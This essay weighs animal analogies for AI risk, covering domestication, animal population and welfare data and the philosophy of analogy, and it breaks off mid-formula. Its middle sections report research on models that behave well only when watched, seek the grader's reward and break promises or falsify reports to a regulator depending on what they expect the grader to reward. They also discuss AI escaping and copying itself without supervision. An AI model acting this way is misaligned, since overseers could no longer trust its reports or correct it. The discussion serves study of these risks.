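A company with competitors may not be free to select for whatever it likes. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can make a product safer if customers care about safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competing operators would cut corners. No government racing others for powerful AI would want one that turned on its makers.

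These examples are fair, though they depend on failures that everyone can see. Passengers know when an aeroplane has crashed, and a regulator can usually find out why. If an AI behaves well whenever someone is checking and badly at other times, customers and regulators have little evidence of the problem, and its maker will not lose business until the damage is done.

Boudry and Friederich discuss how little developers understand of what goes on inside their models. They reply that this was normal in breeding, where people had no idea how inheritance worked but still usually got the animals and crops they wanted. Breeders can select deliberately without that knowledge, because they still decide which plants to keep. But some of the potato varieties they bred turned out to be poisonous, a trait nobody had selected for.

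### Breeders get what they select for

Hendrycks anticipated part of the reply about domestication, arguing that an AI that understood how people were choosing between systems could hide its selfishness to get selected. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason to expect that.

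Their answer deals with selfishness, but a different trait could survive selection even if no animal starts out selfish. Suppose a breeder has 100 dogs. Ten are friendly to everyone, ten are friendly only when the breeder is watching, and 80 are bad-tempered. The breeder keeps only those that behave well in front of him and breeds another 100 dogs from them. If puppies take after their parents, 50 of the new dogs are friendly to everyone and 50 are friendly only when he is watching. Repeating the test doesn't change this split, since both kinds pass every time. Although the breeder controlled all reproduction and selected against bad temper, he now has five times as many dogs that are friendly only when watched.

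Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the same equation for the training of a language model. Training makes some of a model's outputs more frequent and others less so, much as breeding changes how common each kind of dog is. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the equation says that

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

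where *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is its number of offspring, *w̄* is the average number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In the example, *z* is 1 for a dog that is friendly only when watched and 0 for any other. Each of the 20 dogs that pass has five offspring on average and the rest have none, so *w̄* is 1. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the share of these dogs rises by 40 percentage points, from 10 to 50 percent. The breeder's intentions appear nowhere in the equation. A trait spreads if it goes along with passing the test, whether or not anyone wanted it.

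The full equation has a second term, for changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. This term is zero for a trait that can be scored from the output alone, because the same output gets the same score at every stage of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* notes that traits inside the model are harder to follow, since the model may represent them differently as training goes on. Motives are probably traits of this kind.

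Real dogs are unlikely to fool a breeder for long, because they do not know what a breeding programme is. A language model's training data, however, includes a great deal of text about how developers train and grade language models. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes the golden retriever a less reassuring comparison.

### Models that learn to please the grader

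In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model is *reward-seeking* if it acts on what it expects the grader to reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from *reward-hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An AI that steered a boat in circles to collect points in a video game was reward-hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers wanted.

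A model of the second sort looks the same as a trustworthy one for as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models took the grader to reward:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
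2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

For example, if the grader is said to prefer double quotation marks in computer code, the gap is the rate of double quotation marks in the first copy minus the rate in the second. A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference. The second authority is included because, in early trials, models told about only one authority's taste often treated it as shared by others. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well either, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

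Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, each trained to please a different target: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users on average slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

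They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader on trivial matters of coding style. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between the other authorities, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

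The most striking results concern honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
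| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent figure is close to the rate at which the late snapshot broke the promise before it had seen any documents, so the documents did little to teach it to lie. The larger effect was in the other direction, since the late snapshot became honest once it had learned that honesty earned the reward. This responsiveness might please a breeder, but it also means that the model's honesty depends on what it expects the judge to reward, and there may be no judge when honesty matters most. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

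They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The gap on one point of coding style, averaged over the conflicts that involved the grader, was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to hack its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Training models to cheat therefore seems to increase reward-seeking, though by very different amounts.

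#### How far the result extends

The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so they are not the product that customers used. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This course project on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

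Guided selection can also spread traits that people want. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a broader programme. The resulting model did better on dozens of evaluations, including tests for deception and reward-hacking, even in areas that the extra training had not covered. The gains persisted when testers tried to push the model towards harm. This is the best evidence here for the golden retriever analogy, because it suggests that good behaviour selected in one setting can carry over to others. However, a model that had only become better at recognising what graders approve of would also do well on many of these evaluations.

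Whether such a model becomes common depends on which traits its training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and reports tests of it on several training set-ups. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

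To see why, suppose, as a simplification, that training consists of 1,000 exercises of one kind. A trick that works only on that kind can earn 1,000 rewards, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If training instead consists of ten exercises of each of 100 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can earn just ten rewards, while the general habit can still earn 1,000.

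Variety alone does not favour a model that follows the grader, though, because sincerely trying to do what the developers meant also works everywhere. The two kinds of model earn the same rewards as long as the grader is right, but when the grader makes a mistake, the model that follows the grader scores higher. Much therefore depends on how often graders are wrong, which the comparison with dogs cannot help us estimate.

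### When the animals choose their own mates

All of this assumes that people still decide which systems to copy. Animals that escape and breed without human control go feral, and blind selection takes over again. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could well evolve a drive to survive and dominate if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for money and computing power. They borrow an extreme case from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce.

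They add that an escaped AI need not evolve blindly, since a sufficiently intelligent one would probably plan its own successors. Selfishness is then less likely to arise through natural selection. But the AI would choose its successors by its own preferences, including any that its graders had rewarded by mistake, and people could no longer correct those preferences by deciding which systems to copy.

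## What happened to the animals: the record under four measures

Each of these arguments starts from a claim about how some animal has fared under people, and few speakers check it. Schmidhuber said that the world's ants weigh about as much as its people, but the best estimate is a fifth of that. Speakers more often err by looking at only one outcome. The table shows roughly how eight animals have fared on four measures.

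| Animal | Survival of the species | Numbers | Welfare of individuals | Control over breeding and land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Endangered | 172,000–300,000, down from perhaps 1 million in 1900 | Mixed: some protected, others hunted | Choose their mates, but are losing land |
| Gorillas | Endangered or critically endangered | Under 370,000; mountain gorillas rising, others falling | Mixed: some get veterinary care, others are hunted | Choose their mates; people set the boundaries |
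| Ants | Secure as a group | About 20 quadrillion | Unknown | Almost complete, except where people build |
| Dogs | Secure | 700 million to 1 billion | From pampered pets to hungry strays | Little for pets, more for strays |
| Wolves | Secure, but gone from much of their old range | Perhaps 200,000–250,000 | Hard to judge | Choose their mates; people decide where they may live |
| Chickens | Secure | Over 20 billion | Very poor for most | Almost none |
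| Horses | Secure | Far below their peak around 1910 | Mixed | Little |
| Passenger pigeon | Extinct since 1914 | None, down from billions | Hunters killed them in vast numbers | Lost much of its forest |

### Numbers

The ant figure comes from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), in which Schultheiss and colleagues combined 489 studies from every continent where ants live. For each type of habitat, they multiplied the number of ants per square metre of leaf litter by the habitat's area, then added estimates for ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest. The total was about 20 quadrillion, give or take 5 quadrillion, or roughly 2.5 million ants per person. They expect the true number to be higher because they had little data from Africa and northern Asia and left out ants that live underground.

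A separate estimate of the weight of the world's ants is close to that of Schultheiss and colleagues. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) put the dry weight of insects and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about a tenth. Carbon is roughly half of an animal's dry weight, so those ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon, compared with the 12 million tonnes that Schultheiss and colleagues calculated for all ants. In *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, Fayle and Klimes (2022) call the Schultheiss count a great improvement on earlier estimates, but they stress how uncertain such totals have been.

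Among larger animals, the most numerous tend to be those that people breed. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the weight of the world's poultry at around 30 million tonnes. If the average bird weighs 1.3 kilograms, that is about 23 billion birds, most of them chickens. Wild birds weigh less in total, with estimates ranging from 5 to 24 million tonnes depending on the method.

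Livestock and pets account for 59 percent of the weight of all mammals, people for 36 percent and wild mammals for 5 percent (Greenspoon et al., 2023). *The global biomass of wild mammals*, the source of these shares, estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and people about 390 million. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The figures for wild mammals are the least certain. Researchers had population reports for only about 6 percent of land mammal species and used a statistical model for the rest, and the estimate of 40 million tonnes for marine mammals could be off by a factor of two either way. Still, no plausible correction would bring the total for wild mammals close to that for livestock.

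Chimpanzee numbers, by contrast, have fallen. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of the diseases that apes catch from people, gives a population of around 1 million at the start of the twentieth century and 172,000 to 300,000 today. That is a fall of 70 to 83 percent, though the starting figure is little more than an informed guess because nobody carried out a census in 1900. Chimpanzees have also disappeared from 4 of the 25 countries where they used to live: Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo.

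### Guarded and unguarded gorillas

Gorilla populations have fared differently. Mountain gorillas live in the Virunga mountains, where Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and in Uganda's Bwindi forest. In the early 1970s, 260 to 290 were left in the Virungas. According to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*, that population had recovered to between 639 and 669 by 2015–16, after growing by 3 to 4 percent a year since 2003.

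The last full count of both mountain gorilla populations came to 1,063. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that preliminary results from a new census show a further increase. In 2018, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered" on its Red List of threatened species.

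This recovery took an unusual amount of work. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* distinguishes conventional conservation, which tries to reduce the harm people do, from "extreme" conservation, which actively helps individual animals. Staff watch the gorillas closely, and vets treat those whose lives are in danger. About 60 percent of the Virunga gorillas are used to having people nearby, and these groups, which get the extra care, account for almost all the population growth. Tourists pay to see the gorillas, and nearby communities receive a share of the money. A Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that this helps people see the animals as a livelihood instead of a threat.

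Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species and live in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* describes how armed groups in mining camps hunted them for meat during the civil war, and estimates that their number fell from 16,900 to 3,800. Knauth (2026), in *Studie*, describes a newer IUCN assessment that found a fall of about 60 percent in some 20 years, with slightly fewer than 7,000 animals left. The higher number is probably due to better counting rather than population growth, because even if the 3,800 gorillas estimated in 2016 had increased by 4 percent a year, there would be only about 5,600 now.

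People are more intelligent than both kinds of gorilla by the same margin, so the gap in intelligence cannot explain why the Virunga population grew while Grauer's gorillas lost more than half their number. The difference came from what people around them did. In the Virungas, governments and charities paid for guards and vets, and tourism gave local people a reason to want the gorillas alive. Grauer's gorillas had fewer of these advantages and faced many more armed men hunting for food, although conservation work kept their numbers fairly stable in some areas despite the fighting.

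Mountain gorillas are a success, but they are only about 0.3 percent of all gorillas. Nearly all the others are western gorillas, which *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history* puts at around 360,000. Their numbers are falling, though it is unclear how fast. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a decline of more than 80 percent in 20 years, which is hard to believe because it would mean there were at least 1.8 million western gorillas two decades earlier.

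### Welfare

Researchers can't count welfare the way they count gorilla nests, so comparisons here are rougher. Chickens are the clearest case. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, using figures reported by governments, estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion a year. That is about three times the number alive at any moment, because a chicken raised for meat typically lives only about six weeks. Most of these birds spend that time in crowded sheds, and breeders have selected them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

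Chickens therefore do better on numbers than any other bird or mammal in the table, but worse on welfare than any other that is not extinct. Fast growth and crowding harm the birds, but they also make chicken meat cheap, so people buy a lot of it and farmers keep many birds. Anyone who argues that an AI would treat us well because we might be useful to it should explain why our usefulness would not harm our welfare in the same way.

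Dogs have a better reputation, but it comes mainly from pets. Common estimates of the world's dog population run from 700 to 900 million, and Our World in Data considers about 1 billion plausible, if on the high side. These totals include feral dogs, which nobody has counted reliably. When Wozniak and Musk compared people to pet dogs, they were presumably thinking of a Labrador with a home, not a stray scavenging at a rubbish dump. Many pugs, even loved ones, struggle to breathe because breeders like flat faces.

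The growth in mountain gorilla numbers has itself caused problems. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* reports up to six times as many encounters between groups in some areas, now that more gorillas share the same forest. These encounters can turn violent and sometimes kill adult males and infants. Contact with people also exposes gorillas to human diseases, which the Ugandan official counts among their biggest threats. A rising population does not by itself mean that each animal lives better, though daily visits by guards probably still do the gorillas more good than harm.

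Comparing the welfare of kept and wild animals is harder still, because the answer depends partly on how much one values freedom. A wolf can roam but may starve in a bad winter, while a kennelled dog is fed every day but confined. Scientists do not know whether ants have any welfare to measure.

### Control over breeding and land

Ants come out on top here. They choose where to nest, and people interfere only with the colonies they run into.

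Mountain gorillas choose their own mates but do not control how much forest they have, which is very close to the situation Russell worries about. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* gives the areas of their two forests as 455 and 329 square kilometres, which together is about the area of New York City. Dense human settlement surrounds both forests, and *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* describes their room to expand as extremely limited.

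Most chickens have no control over land or breeding. Companies decide which birds reproduce, machines incubate the eggs, and a typical meat chicken never meets its parents. Dogs with more control over their lives often have worse welfare. Owners decide whether a pet may breed, and many have it neutered. A stray finds its own mate and goes where it likes, but it has to find its own food and gets no veterinary care.

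The order of the animals therefore depends on the measure. Ants rank first by numbers, followed by chickens and then dogs, with wolves and apes far behind. Ants also rank first by control, but wolves and apes rank above pet dogs, and chickens rank last among the animals that are not extinct.

### Dogs and wolves

Dogs and today's grey wolves descend from the same ancient wolves, and the two lines had separated by about 15,000 years ago. Nobody has counted the world's wolves, but common estimates put them at 200,000 to 250,000. By these estimates, there are roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dogs for every wolf.

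People wiped out wolves in Britain and in nearly all of the United States outside Alaska, mainly because wolves killed livestock and competed with hunters for game. Wild boar have benefited from the loss of wolves, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. Over the same centuries, people fed dogs, bred them and took them to every inhabited continent.

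The split between domestic and wild animals is even sharper for cattle. They now make up 38 percent of the weight of all mammals, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. In both cases, people bred large numbers of the animals they could use and killed or displaced their wild relatives.

Dogs and wolves started with nearly the same bodies and brains, and both faced a stronger species, humans. Their fates diverged because dogs helped people hunt and guard, while wolves ate their sheep. Someone who predicts our future under AI from the example of dogs has picked the branch that flourished, and needs a reason to think that people would be in the dogs' position rather than the wolves'. An observer watching the ancestral wolves 30,000 years ago could not have told from the animals alone which branch would flourish.

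### The date of the comparison

In 1975, fewer than 300 gorillas lived in the Virungas, and an observer might reasonably have expected them to disappear. Fifty years later, the same population is a standard example of successful conservation. Wolves have had a similar reversal in some places. The United States government paid hunters to kill them in the early twentieth century, and in 1995 it brought wolves from Canada to Yellowstone National Park.

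Whales went through both phases too. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that hunting whales and other marine mammals cut their total weight to about a fifth of what it had been. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s.

Human intelligence hardly changed during any of these reversals, but people's wealth and values did. The cases of apes and whales give some support to the optimistic view that powerful beings become kinder as they grow richer, but industrial chicken farming expanded enormously during the same decades. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* finds that people in the region are eating more wild meat and that the spread of hunting with guns threatens primates. Protection also tended to arrive after most of the damage. The gorillas got vets when a few hundred were left, and they did not get back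 the land that farmers had already cleared.

This makes it risky to treat today's figures as the final result. People have dominated the Virunga gorillas' surroundings for much longer than they have protected the gorillas, and a long war or a collapse in tourism could reverse the gains. Anyone who bases a prediction about AI on how people treat apes should therefore specify which decade they mean.

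### Extinction and survivorship bias

The common analogies use apes, ants, dogs, farm animals and horses, all of which still exist. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. Suppose people encounter 20 species of large animal and 10 die out. Someone who later judges by the animals in the local zoo will find no extinctions, and would find none even if 19 had died out, because a zoo has only surviving species.

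The passenger pigeon is one of the missing cases. Billions lived in North America in the nineteenth century. Hunters shot and netted them for the market while settlers cut down their forests, and the last one died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. A few decades earlier, an observer who measured only population would have judged the species a success.

The greatest losses among large animals happened before written records. Bar-On and colleagues report that about half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that people contributed to this. Researchers have long disputed how much was due to people and how much to a changing climate. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* addresses the question using the DNA of 139 large species that survived, since a population's past size leaves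 traces in its genes. The population had shrunk in 91 percent of these species, and the timing fitted the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than it fitted changes in climate. The total number of large animals fell by an estimated 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years. The familiar analogies draw on surviving species, most of which also declined.

These prehistoric totals are much less certain than a gorilla census. Bar-On and colleagues call their comparison with the time before humans a crude first step, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that journalists and campaigners who repeat it have largely ignored the uncertainty. The extinctions are more certain than the totals because the lost species left bones.

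Extinctions since 1500 look much rarer. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* counts 102 lost genera (groups of closely related species), or 0.45 percent of the 22,760 genera that the IUCN has assessed. The passenger pigeon was the only species in its genus, so the genus died out with it. The percentage is low partly because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and partly because the count covers only about 500 years and includes plants and small animals that people seldom hunt.

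Records of recent extinctions also have gaps. The IUCN has assessed 27,363 invertebrate species, of which 384, or 1.4 percent, are extinct, according to *This is the way the world ends*. But there are more than 7 million invertebrate species, and biologists may have concentrated on groups they already knew to be in trouble, which would make the percentage too high. On the other hand, many species have probably died out before anyone described them, and these "dark extinctions" hardly appear in the figures.

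Comparing AI takeover only to what happened to familiar animals leaves out mild outcomes as well as extinctions. Rodents and bats make up over 90 percent of all individual mammals, according to a separate Our World in Data article, yet hardly anyone uses bats as the comparison. People leave most bats alone most of the time. Including all the missing animals would therefore add many cases of indifference along with the extinctions, and the overall result would depend, as it did with ocean species, on which animals are counted. The average person, children included, weighs about 50 kilograms, which is above the minimum weight for the group of mammals that lost half its species. The share of species lost in that group is more than a hundred times the share of genera lost since 1500.

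## When an animal case is evidence, and how to choose one

Given this mixed record, one response is to stop arguing from animals altogether. Matthew Barnett comes close to recommending this in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He lists ten comparisons people have drawn with AI, including an engineered virus, nuclear weapons, an act of summoning, and an octopus whose behaviour researchers have to guess from its ancestor, the sea snail. He accepts that such comparisons can help explain an idea, but he objects that listeners take them for arguments and come away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, although nobody has a credible model to support it.

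Barnett also thinks that speakers choose comparisons for the image they evoke, as he argued about the chimpanzee and the golden retriever. He would count an analogy as evidence only as one example from a reference class, the set of cases used to calculate a frequency. Doing this properly means finding every relevant case, including those whose image doesn't suit the speaker's argument, and working out the base rate, which nobody who made the well-known animal arguments did. Someone who predicts that AI will treat people as people treat chimpanzees would have to list the other animals that people came to dominate and count how they fared.

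### Replies to Barnett

Barnett mostly prefers direct arguments about how developers build AI. He also offers his own picture, in which AIs learn from human writing, take on roles that people used to fill, and face growing oversight. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. David Manheim, commenting on Barnett's post, replied that it is still reasoning by analogy, only "with extra steps". A trend can continue at the same pace, speed up or stop, and calling the extrapolation "straightforward" obscures the choice among these. Barnett also uses today's language models as his comparison case, and developers might build a superintelligence quite differently.

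Barnett can answer that language models, unlike dogs, are at least a kind of AI, which is a good reason to give them more attention. But people also trust a close comparison more than a remote one, so it can do more damage when it fails. Few people would use ants to predict how AI companies will test their products, but many would assume that tests that work on today's models will work on later ones.

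Other critics answered that an analogy can make one narrow point without matching in every respect. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and students can learn something about waves from the comparison even though a field can't be knotted like a string. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives similar advice in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). He suggests comparing one *aspect* of AI to something, or certain AI systems when people use them in a certain way, rather than AI as a whole. He also separates two claims that the "new species" comparison conflates. He has no doubt that someone will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most powerful AIs will be like this. One such AI is enough for the ape argument if it can take over alone, but the argument requires many more if other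 AIs could stop it.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought giving up analogies would be a mistake because most people need something concrete to think with. He proposed that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival, then explain why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. He thought the podcast that used the baby chimpanzee analogy did this well, since the host brought up Google Maps as an alternative. Barnett objected that hardly any well-informed optimist thinks AI is like Google Maps. Pairing analogies therefore helps only if the other side would defend the rival analogy.

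These replies show that careful people can use analogies well, but they do not meet Barnett's demand that anyone who calls an outcome likely search properly for all the relevant cases. That demand is problematic because such a search requires deciding which cases are relevant.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and those rates alone don't determine which class to use. Suppose we want to estimate how likely people are to die out once a more capable species, or an AI, is competing with them. People fit into each of the classes below.

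| Reference class | Period | Share that died out |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and animal genera that the IUCN has assessed | Since 1500 | 0.45% |
| Great ape species other than people | Since 1500 | 0 of 7 |
| Land mammal species heavier than 40 kg | 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | About half |
| Human species other than *Homo sapiens*, such as Neanderthals | Past 100,000 years | All |

Correct counts can give any answer from 0 to 100 percent, depending on which class of cases is used. There is a reason to use each class. Neanderthals were more like us than any animal is, and they disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, though researchers dispute how much our ancestors contributed. Apes, unlike mammoths, have lived alongside people with guns and chainsaws.

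Choosing the narrowest class that still fits does not solve the problem, because narrow classes have few members and their frequencies are therefore weak evidence. The narrowest class of all, humans living under a superintelligence, has no members yet. The survival of all seven ape species is only modest evidence that apes were safe. If each species had a 35 percent chance of dying out, independently of the others, all seven would still survive with a probability of 0.65⁷, or about 5 percent.

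Treating the probability of a takeover as a degree of belief instead of a frequency may not solve the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that we still have to know which facts about the world should constrain the belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises on every leading interpretation of probability, including those that do not mention frequencies.

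*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. A car insurer, for example, can group drivers by age, town or type of car, and use thousands of claims to find out which grouping predicts best. An AI takeover would happen at most once, so there are no earlier results to test the groupings against.

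People who argue about AI sometimes answer one comparison with another, an exchange they call "reference class tennis". One side cites Neanderthals, the other cites domestic dogs, and this can go on indefinitely. One participant suggested that analogies and reference classes differ only in degree, according to how hard it is to counter them with another comparison. A reference class is good if hardly anyone disputes it. By this standard, the familiar animals are all analogies. To choose between them, we need a reason to think that what happened to one animal would also happen to people, and philosophers have worked on what such a reason must contain.

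### What makes a likeness relevant

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count similarities. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that every similarity not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of how counting goes wrong. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third, and the same is true of congruence. But the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

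An extra similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but the case for life is stronger for that period because cold makes life harder. Similarly, someone who hopes that AI will keep people as pets does not strengthen the argument by adding that people, like dogs, are expensive to feed.

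According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. There are only tests that help to weed out bad arguments. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements in 1966:

1. The comparison case and the target case share observable features.
2. Those features are causally connected to the outcome in the comparison case, and there is no strong reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case.
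3. Nobody has shown that the target case lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the comparison case.

All three seem too strict as stated. The first would exclude the analogy between electric current in a wire and water in a pipe, which works because the same equation describes both. The second would exclude Benjamin Franklin's reasoning in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between those twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

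Hesse's third requirement has a different flaw, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, and among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The first fact is a good reason to guess the second, even though flat and solid shapes differ in many essential ways. The force of the most common objection to animal analogies, that people will build AI whereas animals did not build people, also depends on the conclusion. This difference is essential to whether AI will care about us, but it hardly matters to whether a builder can destroy a home without malice, as in Hawking's anthill.

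Bartha therefore begins with the connection within the comparison case rather than its similarity to the target. His first condition, *prior association*, requires the argument to state a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. His second, *potential for generalization*, requires reason to think the same sort of connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

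Butler's argument from horses and dogs meets the first condition, because mutual dependence clearly explains why people treat those animals well, but it meets the second only as long as machines need people. Wozniak's forecast fails the first condition, because his reasons don't explain why people are kind to dogs. The livestock argument clearly meets the first condition, because people keep livestock for what the animals provide, but there is a critical difference between the cases if AI has no use for anything people provide.

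Passing these tests does not show how probable a forecast is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from arguments that make it worth taking seriously, and interprets Hesse's requirements as serving the second purpose. Charles Darwin used his own analogy similarly in a letter of 1860, writing that the breeding of domestic animals, along with what was known about variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether the hypothesis could explain a large number of facts. The ape argument should be treated the same way. It is a reason to take loss of control seriously, but people then have to study AI to judge how likely it is.

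### Judging a likeness to something that does not exist yet

Bartha's second condition requires that the causal link could hold in the target case, which is hard to judge because people use analogies mainly when they know little about the target. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with laboratory animals. According to *Models and mechanisms*, they have to justify an inference from animals to people even though the two differ in ways that matter, and judge whether an animal is suitable when they have only limited information about people.

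The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the second difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*. Trott describes it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. To know that an animal is a good guide, we would have to know that the same causes operate in the target, but if we knew that, we would not need the animal. The worry for AI is that we cannot tell whether we would be like dogs until we know whether the AI would be fond of us, and once we know that, we no longer need the comparison.

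Steel's way out is to compare the steps by which a cause produces its effect, choosing the steps where a difference is most likely to arise. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces on food. It causes cancer in rats but, as far as experiments had shown, not in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal people resembled, and they could not ethically feed the poison to anyone to find out. Instead they compared how each species breaks it down:

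- The first stage is similar in all three species, though faster in mice.
- In the second stage, mice make the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people do not.
- The poison damages DNA in rats in a characteristic way, and researchers found the same damage in human cells in the laboratory.

They concluded that the rat was the better guide. Rats and mice look much more like each other than either looks like a person, so overall resemblance would not have helped choose between them. The difference that mattered was in one stage of one process. Dogs and wolves pose a similar puzzle because they are close relatives that fared very differently under people.

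Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method works for every kind of question. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison, and those who had eaten it had more liver cancer, so researchers only had to find out whether the poison was to blame. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. He argues that the statistical data economists prefer cannot show that the two cases are similar enough for a prediction, and that economists may have to turn to qualitative evidence. A forecast of how a superintelligence would treat people is predictive. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without tracing any process, but it would be hard to know in advance that a forecast about superintelligence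 was one of them.

#### The same factor can act differently

Khosrowi also shows why it is not enough to find the same causal factor in both cases. Smaller classes, for instance, may help pupils more where teachers are better. In his simplest model, adding one unit of a cause changes the outcome by

*b* + *gW*

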